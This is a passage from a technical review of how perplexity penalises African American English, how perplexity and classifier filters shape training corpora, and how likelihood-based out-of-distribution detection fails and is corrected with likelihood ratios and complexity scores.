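Even with similar token counts, the tokeniser could be a cause, because it might break dialect spellings into unhelpful pieces. The character-by-character test mentioned earlier addresses this. Yang gave nine instruction-tuned models the reasoning questions split into single characters, without changing the models' parameters.

The African American English (AAE) version had the higher predictive entropy in 93.0% of pairs, both with ordinary tokens and with characters. Switching from tokens to characters widened the accuracy gap between the dialects in five models and narrowed it in four. The gap in predictive entropy at the point where the model gives its answer did not change.

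Yang gives conflicting descriptions of how character input affects the size of the gap in predictive entropy over the question itself. Yang writes in the introduction that it narrows the gap, in the results that it does not, and in a figure caption that the gap changes inconsistently from model to model. The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size without the tokeniser's contribution is uncertain.

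When text in both dialects is split into single characters, any remaining difference must come from the characters themselves and how the model's parameters process them. Training sets those parameters, so the result suggests that the models learned something that causes the difference. The tokeniser may still have played a part, because the models were trained on subword tokens, and the way it split each dialect may have shaped what they learned about it. Single-character text is also unusual input for these models in either dialect.

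The 93.0% figure is for predictive entropy, not perplexity. Comparing predictive entropy with mean surprisal gives a clue about the cause. If a model's probabilities matched a dialect perfectly, its mean surprisal would equal its mean predictive entropy, so a dialect that was only less predictable would raise both by the same amount. On the reasoning questions, AAE raised mean surprisal by 0.56 nats but predictive entropy by only 0.29. The models were apparently too confident in continuations that AAE speakers did not use, as one would expect if they had learned the dialect badly. The comparison is rough because the surprisal figure comes from base models and the entropy figure from instruction-tuned ones, and because Yang uses "entropy" and "cross-entropy" loosely when describing the entropy figure.

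### Gradients from matched pairs

Yang also compared the texts' gradients, which give the direction in which training on each text would move a model's parameters. If only content mattered, the AAE and SAE versions of a question would move the parameters in nearly the same direction. Yang computed gradients for nine base models, compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and measured cosine similarity. The matched AAE and SAE questions averaged 0.35, while unrelated SAE questions averaged 0.57. Changing the dialect therefore altered the gradient more than changing the question did.

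Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from, but this measurement doesn't establish that. The gradients from two texts can point in different directions even if neither text is harder to learn from. SAE questions in alternating capitals had an even lower similarity to the originals, 0.29, although their perplexity per token was slightly below that of normal text. Gradient similarity seems to depend on surface form in general, whether or not the model predicts the text well. The unrelated SAE questions also come from the same few benchmarks and may share a format and stock phrases, which would raise their similarity.

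### Perplexity when the context is already in dialect

If a rare dialect raised perplexity mostly when it first appeared, the increase should largely disappear once the context is in that dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* offers a partial test. It split each tweet into a context and a continuation, and measured the perplexity of the continuation in six instruction-tuned models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six gave the SAE continuation lower perplexity than the AAE one, even after an AAE context.

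AAE continuations of AAE contexts had perplexities between 68 and 143, while SAE continuations of SAE contexts had perplexities between 16 and 56. For each model, the AAE perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times the SAE perplexity. A likelihood penalty at every token would produce this gap. However, half a tweet gives a model little text to identify the dialect from, and Gemini's wording may account for some of the difference.

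The same study sorted the tweets by grammatical feature. In all six models, the bias toward SAE was strongest for sentence-level constructions, especially negative concord ("ain't nobody"). It was weaker for markers such as habitual "be" ("He be driving"). In a test with masked passages, *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found the largest perplexity gaps in verb phrases. These constructions consist mostly of common words, so a correction for word frequency would probably miss much of the penalty.

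Other measurements show a gap in the same direction, but they do not use matched pairs, so differences in topic may contribute. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that DeepMind's Gopher models had higher perplexity on tweets from a corpus aligned with African American users than on tweets from a White-aligned corpus. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap did not close. *Classist Tools* (2024) found that Llama 2 and Mistral-7B had lower perplexity on the speech of higher-class characters in British and American television shows.

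Perplexity doesn't capture everything that changes with dialect. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to SAE questions until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAE versions. The two larger models they tested still answered the misspelled questions more accurately than AAE questions of similar perplexity. Inserting AAE grammar by rule also lowered accuracy less than the speakers' rewrites did, even at the highest density of features. Rule-based pairs can therefore understate the effect on accuracy while showing a large rise in perplexity. (Reward models also score the two versions differently, though they do not consistently favour SAE.)

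### How much AAE the training corpora contain

AAE is also rare in the corpora that fall between the extremes given earlier. Over 30 million people speak the dialect, but Deas and colleagues put the share of AAE documents at 0.07% in C4 (a widely used web corpus), 0.08% in the Pile and 0.12% in Dolma. Most of the quality filters they tested were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English.

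The amount of authentic AAE is probably smaller still. Native speakers checked samples from C4 and found AAE features in 45% of the documents that the classifier had given a 50–60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those above 90%. They thought 51% of the documents with such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the dialect, and many did not look human-written. About 12% of the documents labelled as AAE shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are real AAE but not everyday speech.

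If about 42% of the labelled documents contain AAE, and native speakers wrote 49% of those, natural AAE makes up roughly 0.015% of C4, or one document in 7,000. The true figure could be well above or below this, because the speakers who checked the documents did not check a random sample, and the count misses AAE quoted within documents that are mostly in SAE.

These totals also don't show differences within the dialect. C4's developers removed every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. The missing "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common AAE feature before that step but became far less common relative to the others afterward. A model could therefore learn some AAE constructions much better than others from the same corpus.

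### Whether rarity causes the gap

The pairs show that changing a text's form while keeping its meaning nearly fixed can change its likelihood score substantially. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses perplexity to measure safety or quality, whatever the cause. The pairs do not show that rarity in the training data is the cause, because informality, unusual spelling and grammatical distance from Standard American English are also associated with high perplexity. Separating these factors requires changing what a model trains on.

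*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested the effect of more exposure to AAE on a small scale. It fine-tuned six models on continuations that matched the dialect of their context, using a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Perplexity on new AAE text fell in every model, but only by 2.0% to 8.8%. In Phi-4, which improved the most, it fell from 124 to 113, while perplexity on SAE text stayed near 27. The added exposure helped but closed little of the gap. Brief fine-tuning is a weak substitute for seeing more AAE throughout training, so the result doesn't show how much a larger share of AAE in the training data would help.

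An intervention without any training did slightly better than fine-tuning. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on AAE and on SAE, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model was running. This lowered AAE perplexity by 3.5% to 13.3%, more than fine-tuning did in each model. The models had evidently learned more about AAE than they used by default. Scarce training data could explain both the gaps in what they learned and their failure to use the rest, because it gives a model few AAE examples to learn from and makes SAE the safer guess.

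Evidence from translation suggests that other factors matter besides the amount of data. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023) fine-tuned two translation systems on 30 different amounts of dialect data in each of two languages. In some cases a small amount removed the gap in translation quality, but in others the gains were marginal. Vernacular Malay improved quickly in one system and hardly at all in the other, so the benefit of more data also depends on the model and its earlier training.

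The kind of dialect text may matter as well. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) is designed to test this for Québec French. It trains existing models further on different mixes of formal and informal writing, leaves out one genre at a time, and measures perplexity on both Québec French and the standard variety. A comparable experiment for AAE would also need to vary the amount of dialect text while holding its genre fixed.

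## Filtering training data by perplexity

The amount of a dialect in a model's training data depends on how much of it people post online and how much survives filtering. Raw web crawls are full of menus, cookie notices, keyword lists and spam, so developers remove a large part of the text before training, and some use perplexity to decide what to remove. If a variety of English has high perplexity because it is rare, such a filter makes it even rarer in the training data.

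### Scoring pages against Wikipedia

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, built a filtering pipeline for Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of the web every month. It has four steps:

1. The pipeline deletes paragraphs that repeat across pages. These make up 70% of the text.
2. A classifier identifies the language of each page, and the pipeline drops pages where the classifier's best guess scores 0.5 or less.
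3. For each of 48 languages, the developers train a tokeniser and a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, on that language's Wikipedia.
4. The pipeline computes each page's perplexity under the Wikipedia model and sorts the pages of each language into three equal groups: head (lowest perplexity), middle and tail.

A developer can then train on the head alone, or on the head and the middle. This procedure defines "quality" as similarity to Wikipedia, so scores depend on how often language patterns appear there. "He be driving his grandmother to church" would score badly if such sentences were absent from Wikipedia, even if they were common on the web.

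The score partly reflects quality. Keyword lists had high perplexity, and journalism tended to land in the head. Wenzek and colleagues also trained word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) on each group and tested them on analogies. In English, embeddings from the head scored 77.9, those from the middle 74.2 and those from the tail 62.0. In Polish the range was narrower, from 65.3 to 59.9. But the tail also held good text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums with their own jargon. Wenzek and colleagues thought some of this text could be useful, so they deleted nothing based on the score and let users choose the cutoff.

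### Keeping the middle of the distribution

The other procedure needs no reference text. Seo and colleagues reproduced it from a 2024 paper by Zachary Ankner and colleagues to use as a baseline for their own filter. They cut a 6.3-billion-token sample of Dolma into 512-token blocks and trained a small neural model (137 million parameters) on a random 3 billion tokens of it. They then used the model to compute each block's perplexity and removed the blocks with the highest and lowest values until about half the corpus was left.

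Here "quality" means being typical of the corpus. The assumption is that blocks with very high perplexity are noise and that blocks with very low perplexity are too repetitive or trivial to teach a model much. About 81% of the Dolma sample is web pages and only 0.1% is encyclopedic text, so the middle of the perplexity distribution is ordinary web prose. An online shop's product page might fall in the tail of the Wikipedia filter's distribution but near the median of this one.

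### Which websites score badly

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose pages filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creators, took one other page at random from each site, and ran ten quality and language filters on those pages, including the Wikipedia perplexity model from CCNet. The crawls date from 2020 to 2023, and the filters come from models of that period or earlier.

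Lucy and colleagues grouped the sites into 50 topics and compared each topic's average score under different filters. Wikipedia perplexity ranked the topics much as a language identifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.860. Its correlation with a classifier that also used Wikipedia as its reference text was only 0.382, probably because the classifier learned to tell Wikipedia from other web pages and gave little weight to ordinary English words, which appear in both. Perplexity involves no such comparison, so a page can score well just because it consists of common English words in normal sentences.

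If topic made no difference, removing the worst-scoring 10% of pages would remove 10% of the pages on every topic. Filtering by Wikipedia perplexity removed 24% of the pages about women's fashion, 23% of those from online stores and 20% of those about furniture and jewellery. Keeping only the best-scoring 10% retained 24% of pages about law, 20% about universities and research, and 19% about religion. Many low-scoring pages were lists of product names or specifications that had probably accompanied pictures, so much of the topic effect may come from format. Product codes are hard to predict however many shop pages a model has seen, so rarity is not the only explanation.

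Occupations followed a similar pattern. The filter removed 17% of jewellery designers' pages and 15% of fashion designers'. The strict cutoff kept 30% of law clerks' pages and 26% of litigators'. Scores tended to be better for occupations with higher salaries (a correlation of 0.21) and more prestige (0.22). Of the nine model-based filters, only Wikipedia perplexity had a significant correlation with salary, which accounted for only about 4% of the variation between occupations.

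The perplexity filter removed 11% of organisations' pages and 8% of individuals', and individuals scored significantly better in 94% of topics. Lucy and colleagues had predicted that organisations would score better because they can afford editors.

The regional differences were small. In a regression that controlled for topic, page length and type of creator, Asian sites scored 0.10 standard deviations worse than African ones, while European sites scored 0.06 better and American ones 0.05 better. Coming from a core English-speaking country made no significant difference. For comparison, online stores scored 0.38 standard deviations worse than art galleries. Together, these factors explained 8% of the variation in scores. However, Lucy and colleagues started with pages that a language identifier had already accepted as English, which may have excluded the pages most at risk.

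### How filters treat African American English

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on African American English (AAE). They drew equal numbers of AAE and mainstream English texts from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection of Common Crawl pages, using only texts that a dialect classifier had labelled with at least 80% probability. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the AAE texts. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text, which is surprising if filters are more likely to remove AAE because it differs from Wikipedia.

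This is limited evidence about perplexity because only one of the 16 filters was a Wikipedia perplexity filter. The others included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and large models prompted to judge quality. Many of the "AAE" texts may also have been mislabelled. In the native speakers' check of C4, only 31% of the documents given an 80–90% probability of being AAE had features of it, and the share was even lower for documents above 90%. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some of the removed texts were junk that a filter ought to remove. The AAE texts were also about a third shorter on average.

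A second test used sources more certain to contain AAE, namely transcripts of everyday conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven filters were most likely to keep the transcripts, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. However, few such transcripts exist online for a crawler to find. The test also had no matching texts in Standard American English (SAE), so it does not show whether the filters disadvantage everyday AAE.

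Yang's matched pairs allow a rough estimate of how perplexity filters would affect a group's texts. In *AboutMe*, a tenth of pages had a Wikipedia perplexity below 268 and a tenth had one above 2,226. If the logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.8 nats. The table shows what share of a group's texts each procedure would keep if the group's mean surprisal were 0.56 nats higher, the gap Yang found in reasoning questions, or 1.06 nats higher, the gap in tweets.

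| Extra surprisal per token | Keep the lowest third | Keep the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 50% |
| 0.56 nats | 13% | 41% |
| 1.06 nats | 4% | 23% |

Yang measured these gaps with neural models, and a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia might produce larger or smaller ones. The spread of perplexities may also differ between the two procedures. Still, the comparison suggests that keeping only the lowest perplexities removes much more of a rare dialect than keeping the middle does, because the whole cut comes from the high-perplexity end.

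### Filtering on word frequency alone

Seo and colleagues' own method, the prior-based filter, uses only token priors and ignores context. They reason that very common words, such as "the" and "is", mostly serve a grammatical function, while rarer words carry content. They expect well-formed text to mix the two in fairly steady proportions, so a document with an unusual mix is probably noise.

Each document d gets two scores, the mean of its log priors and the standard deviation of its priors, where p(x) is the prior of token x:

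μ(d) = mean of ln p(x) over the tokens of d

σ(d) = standard deviation of p(x) over the tokens of d

The filter finds the median of each score over the whole corpus, M_μ and M_σ, and measures how far each document lies from it:

δ_μ(d) = |μ(d) − M_μ|  and  δ_σ(d) = |σ(d) − M_σ|

It then removes the documents with the largest distances, an equal number for each measure, until the corpus reaches the target size. Documents at one extreme of μ were mostly blank lines, and those at the other were mostly foreign scripts or special characters. Documents with extreme values of σ were often lists of nouns with no sentence structure. Because σ uses the priors rather than their logarithms, it depends mainly on the few most common tokens.

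With the sign reversed, μ is the mean surprisal a document would have under a model that knew only word frequencies. Much of the dialect penalty comes from the order of common words, which a filter based on μ cannot detect, so the filter would not necessarily harm rare dialects. For example, changing "is" to "be" in "He is driving his grandmother to church" would lower μ by only 0.1 nats if "be" were half as common as "is". The filter would respond more to spellings such as "buildin'" and to missing grammatical words, as in "he running". Nobody has tested this, since Seo and colleagues' experiments on minority text used Chinese, Turkish, code and invented terms.

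Seo and colleagues tested whether the filter would discard technical writing by inserting made-up words, each consisting of two very rare tokens, into 1,000 ordinary blocks of 512 tokens. The share of blocks that stayed within the middle half of the distribution was 98% with seven insertions, 91% with eight and 67% with nine. The title of a Wikipedia article appears about once per block of its own text, so one specialist term should not cause a block to be discarded. But the test blocks started near the centre of the distribution, and the steep fall after seven insertions suggests that text with unusual words in every sentence would be at risk.

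To compare the filters, Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the half of the corpus that each filter selected and tested them on 20 benchmarks. A score of 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| | No filter | Perplexity | Token priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 5.52 | 9.98 | 9.53 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.44 | 11.91 | 11.27 |
| Language understanding | 6.14 | 7.34 | 10.31 |
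| Symbolic problem solving | 13.22 | 7.91 | 11.13 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| Average | 5.78 | 8.22 | 9.20 |

The prior-based filter had the best average and took 15 minutes, while the perplexity filter took 216 hours of GPU time. The models are weak and score close to chance, so small differences may mean little. The prior-based filter also beat the perplexity filter with 137-million-parameter models, averaging 6.65 versus 5.26, and in larger experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

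Symbolic problem solving, which covers mathematics and programming, is the exception to the general improvement. The unfiltered model scored highest, and perplexity filtering lowered that score by 40%. Seo and colleagues conclude that perplexity filtering removed small but useful parts of the corpus; code makes up 13.4% of the Dolma sample. When they repeated the comparison on a corpus made up mainly of code, perplexity filtering raised the larger model's average on symbolic tasks from 9.51 to 11.21. This is consistent with the filter having removed code from Dolma because it was in the minority, although the smaller model's average fell slightly, from 10.15 to 9.82. The filter removes text with very low perplexity as well as very high, so it may also have removed some code for being too predictable.

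### Unlearnable or merely scarce

Seo and colleagues' case for removing rare text rests on their experiment with Chinese documents in an English corpus. They counted how many of the added documents landed in the most extreme 10% by μ. Nearly all the Chinese ones did at 1% of the English, but above 20% no more did than random selection would give. With Turkish the change was more gradual:

| Turkish text as a share of the English | Turkish documents flagged |
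|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 13% |

The Chinese result follows almost directly from the formula. Chinese characters seldom occur in English text, so the prior of a Chinese token is its share of the Chinese text multiplied by the Chinese share of the mix, h. Every Chinese document's μ therefore includes the term ln h, which is −4.6 when the ratio is 1 to 100 and −1.8 when it is 20 to 100. The prior-based filter adds ln h to the log-probability of every token because it has no context from which to identify the source, whereas a perfect language model would add it only once per text from a rare source. Turkish is written in Latin letters and shares many tokens with English, which probably explains why the filter flagged less of it at 1%.

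The experiment shows that the filter responds to a language's share of the corpus. It doesn't show that a model could learn Chinese at 20% but not at 1%, because Seo and colleagues trained no models on these mixtures. What a model can learn probably depends more on the amount of text than on its share. The filter would treat 1% the same way in any corpus, though it amounts to 60 million tokens in the 6-billion-token sample used in these experiments and 30 billion in the full 3-trillion-token Dolma corpus.

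The other interpretation is that filters reinforce the crawl's existing imbalances by removing text because people like its authors are rare in the crawl. The scores on symbolic tasks support this for code, since the unfiltered model did best and had evidently learned something useful from text that the filters removed. The same could be true of AAE, given how much it shares with SAE, but no one has measured what AAE text contributes before and after filtering.

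Developers might not notice the harm. A filter that raises the average benchmark score from 5.78 to 8.22 looks like a clear success, and Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks guiding such choices are unlikely to contain AAE. Harm to code performance would probably be easier to notice, because code has its own tests.

### When a filtered model scores the next corpus

A developer might filter a crawl, train a model on what remains, and later use that model to score a new crawl. If the first filter removed a disproportionate amount of text in a rare dialect, the model was trained on less of it and assigns it higher surprisal. The second filter then removes more of it than the first did, and a model trained on the result is trained on even less.

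None of these studies ran such a loop, but the earlier figures can be used to estimate its effect. If a dialect has 1.06 nats of extra surprisal and the filter keeps the middle half of texts, the first round keeps 23% of the dialect's texts and about 50% of the rest, so the dialect's share falls to 47% of its level in the crawl. If the loss on the dialect is 2.5 nats and follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier example, a model trained on the filtered text would give the dialect about 0.10 nats more surprisal. Scoring with that model would reduce the dialect's share to 41% of the original in the second round. Repeating the process would reduce it to 40% in the third round and eventually to about 39%.

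Under these assumptions, most of the damage happens in the first round. The loop levels off because each new crawl brings the dialect back at its original share. The damage would be worse if the crawls changed, for example because people published a lot of text from models that seldom write in the dialect. Losses also multiply when a developer filters a corpus that someone else has already filtered. Two independent filters that each cut the dialect's share to 47% of its previous level would together leave 22% of the original share. Such layering is common. For example, Dolma had already been through rule-based, language and toxicity filters before Seo and colleagues applied theirs.

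The choice of scorer can prevent the loop. A scorer trained on Wikipedia has the same bias at every crawl, but earlier filtering does not make that bias worse. Training a new scorer on a random sample of the new corpus, as in the median-distance procedure, also works if that corpus is still unfiltered.

### Separate thresholds, adjusted counts and classifiers

One remedy, used by Wenzek and colleagues, is to set separate perplexity thresholds for each language. Their English model was trained on about 45 times as much Wikipedia text as their Gujarati model, and perplexity distributions varied widely between languages. They attributed this variation to the size of each Wikipedia rather than to differences in page quality. A single cutoff would have confused the amount of training text with the quality of the pages. Splitting each language's pages into equal thirds by perplexity avoids this,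 but it assumes that every language has the same proportion of good pages.

Dialects don't get this protection, because a language identifier that recognises AAE at all labels it as English. A separate threshold for AAE would require a dialect classifier, and the native speakers' checks show how unreliable such classifiers can be on web pages.

Seo and colleagues suggest changing the frequency counts instead. When they added an equal amount of code to the text used to estimate priors, code tokens became less rare. The symbolic score rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and the average from 9.20 to 9.48. Using σ without μ raised the symbolic score slightly more, to 12.40, but lowered the average to 8.70. Adding text to the counts works only for groups that a developer has thought of and has text for, which is a problem for AAE because authentic examples are scarce.

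Other developers replace perplexity with a classifier that separates examples of good text from ordinary web pages. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, such a classifier preserved more symbolic ability than perplexity did (11.93 against 7.91) but scored lower on average (7.09 against 8.22). A classifier that they trained with question-and-answer text and instruction data as the good examples gave well-formed passages resembling news articles a 0% chance of being high quality and some nonsense a 100% chance. They suspect that it had partly learned to recognise the format.

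In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The filter was a logistic regression that separated books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from a random sample of Common Crawl. It computed no perplexities, though it is easy to mistake for a perplexity filter. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and found that schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, and going from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one raised it by seven. School and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14% of the variation in scores.

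The classifier's scores were also only weakly related to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news sources with high and low ratings for factual accuracy. Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. The classifier scored essays about advertising 67 points higher than those on the baseline question.

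A classifier can sharply reduce a dialect's share of a corpus without using perplexity. FineWeb-Edu's developers selected its pages with a classifier trained on a large model's ratings of educational value. About 0.0009% of its documents are in African American English, the lowest share that Deas and colleagues found. The share in FineWeb, the same developers' broader web corpus, is about 0.03%, roughly thirty times as high.

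## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and the likelihood-ratio correction

A deployed system can score its inputs the same way developers score training data. A bank's support model, for example, might send a human any message with an unusually low likelihood, because models are more likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. Flagging low-likelihood inputs goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. This method assumes that a model trained on one kind of input gives lower likelihoods to every other kind.

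### Images the model never saw

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They measured surprisal in bits per dimension, which is an image's total surprisal divided by its number of colour values. The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so a house number had about 3,300 fewer bits of surprisal on average, and a detector looking for improbable images would have flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs first.

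Two other types of image model failed in the same way, and so did Glow when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods, so the failure ran in only one direction. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, found the same problem in a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. The training set had surprisingly little effect on how their image collections ranked by likelihood.

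### Why frequency alone cannot explain this

CIFAR-10 contains no photographs of house numbers. If likelihood simply followed training frequency, a model trained on CIFAR-10 would have assigned them lower likelihoods than new photographs like those in its training set.

Measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues suggest how familiarity and difficulty together affect surprisal. A Glow model trained on images of house numbers assigned new ones 2.057 bits per dimension, a rough measure of how hard they are to predict after training on similar images. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned the house numbers 0.33 bits more because they were unfamiliar. But CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits per dimension even under their own model, 1.41 more than house numbers did under theirs. Lack of exposure raised the surprisal of house numbers, as a frequency account predicts, but by much less than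 the difference in difficulty between the two collections.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, provide more direct evidence. They took the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihoods, which were the busiest and most textured, and trained new models on those alone. The new models still gave simple images the highest likelihoods. Glow's new ranking of test images had a rank correlation of 1.00 with its original ranking, and the correlation for two other models was between 0.80 and 0.98. Lu and colleagues then trained each model on one complex image. The correlation stayed above 0.8 for Glow and above 0.9 for iGPT, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, but fell to 0.13 for PixelCNN++, which seemed to give higher likelihoods to images that looked like its single training image. Simple images can therefore score well even if they were rare or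 absent in training.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that house numbers score well because their pixel values have about the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding a little noise to the house numbers. The variance hardly changed, but the likelihoods fell below those of CIFAR-10, so variance cannot explain the high scores. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes other proposals, including errors in the models' estimates and the influence of low-level features that many image collections share.

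Another proposal is that the most probable inputs are not typical ones. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts because nearly all sequences include some tails. A flat-coloured image may likewise be highly probable but atypical. This suggests flagging inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. This test would catch the house numbers, but it would still flag a dialect with high surprisal.

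A model that fits its training data better won't necessarily be better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which detection improves steadily as the researchers make the fit worse.

None of this rules out training frequency as a cause of the dialect gap. The two versions in a matched pair have the same content, so they probably differ much less in difficulty than a photograph of a dog and one of a house number. Unfamiliarity can therefore account for more of the difference between them. There is also some evidence that perplexity on text reflects exposure. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used perplexity to measure how far statements were from a model's training data, and reached the same conclusions with counts of word sequences instead.

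### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the best-known correction. They assume that every input x has a background part, x_B, which reflects general statistics of the data, and a foreground part, x_F, which carries the patterns specific to the training distribution. (They call the foreground "semantic".) In a picture of a shoe the background might be the empty space around it, and in a sentence it might be the common function words. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product:

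p(x) = p(x_B) × p(x_F)

A large background can dominate this product. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second model, p₀, that captures only the background, and take the logarithm of the ratio between the two models:

ln [ p(x) / p₀(x) ] = ln [ p(x_B) / p₀(x_B) ] + ln [ p(x_F) / p₀(x_F) ]

If both models predict the background equally well, the first term on the right is about zero and only the foreground term remains. Nobody has to mark which pixels or words are background, because their contributions to the ratio cancel. A low ratio means training on the real data did little to improve the prediction, so the input is probably out-of-distribution.

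Ren and colleagues train the background model on a corrupted version of the training data. They select positions at random, usually 10–20%, and replace the value at each with a random alternative. This breaks up specific patterns but leaves the overall composition roughly intact. They also penalise large parameters, which discourages the model from memorising details. They choose the amount of corruption using a small set of out-of-distribution examples, different from those in the final test.

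The method assumes that background and foreground are independent, which is doubtful for text, where style and topic are often correlated. It also assumes that the corruption destroys the foreground without damaging the background. Most importantly for dialects, it assumes that the two models predict the background equally well.

These are the AUROCs before and after the correction, averaged over ten runs:

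| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | DNA from 60 classes discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

On both pairs of image collections, the raw likelihood did far worse than guessing. In the clothing experiment, an image's likelihood had a 0.85 correlation with its share of empty pixels. Images of digits have more empty pixels than images of clothes, and the likelihood ratio removed this advantage.

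The DNA experiment is the closest of the three to the problem of word frequency in text. GC-content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C rather than A or T, ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and Ren and colleagues found that it strongly affected the likelihood of a sequence. A new bacterium could therefore score better than a known one because of its letter composition, even if it had none of the known one's characteristic patterns. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content, but it improved detection only modestly. At a threshold that gave an 80% true positive rate, the false positive rate fell from 66% to 47%, which is still too high for most medical uses.

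### Complexity as the confound

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, argue that the problem is complexity in general. When they smoothed images of random noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, the likelihood rose with the amount of smoothing. They then used the size of images after lossless compression to estimate their complexity. Across 12 image collections, compressed size had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the likelihood from models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed size alone would have detected out-of-distribution images about as accurately as the likelihood did.

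Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the surprisal, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S(x) means that the model predicted the image worse than its complexity would suggest. S(x) is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that stores an image in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^−L. The compressor replaces the background model, so this method requires no extra training and no choice of corruption rate.

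With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped less when the test images were about as complex as the training images. For CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in other categories, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. For another photograph collection, PixelCNN++ did worse after the correction.

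The two explanations overlap, since an image that is mostly empty is also easy to compress. The results do not show that the corrections remove the models' preference for simple images. After Lu and colleagues applied a version of the complexity correction to Glow, its ranking of CIFAR-10 images still had a correlation of 0.96 with a ranking from simplest to most complex. They used ordinary JPEG file sizes, so this was not an exact replication, but it suggests that a correction can separate two collections of images while leaving most of the bias within each.

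Dauncey and colleagues changed how 20 photographs encoded colour, without changing their content, and the images' likelihood scores changed by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. That range is wider than the gap in scores between CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The scores changed because image models like Glow assign densities, which depend on the units of measurement. Language models don't have this problem because they assign probabilities to discrete tokens.

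### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, applied the distinction between background and foreground to text classification. They call features semantic if they are related to the label a classifier must predict, such as "best" in a positive review. Background features, such as whether a review mentions a film or a book, are unrelated to the label. A background shift changes the style or domain, while a semantic shift changes the meaning in a way that matters for the task, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers.

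They compared two detectors. One fine-tunes the small language model GPT-2 on the in-distribution texts and flags high perplexity. The other trains a classifier on the same texts and flags inputs for which its most probable label has a low probability. Bayes' rule suggests that the two should respond differently. Write b for the background features, s for the semantic features and y for the label. If b is independent of both s and y, then:

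p(y | b, s) ∝ p(b) × p(s | y) × p(y) ∝ p(s | y) × p(y)

An ideal classifier's confidence depends only on meaning, because the background term is the same for every label and cancels. Perplexity includes both the background and the meaning.

| In-distribution texts | Out-of-distribution texts | Type of shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
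| Long film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
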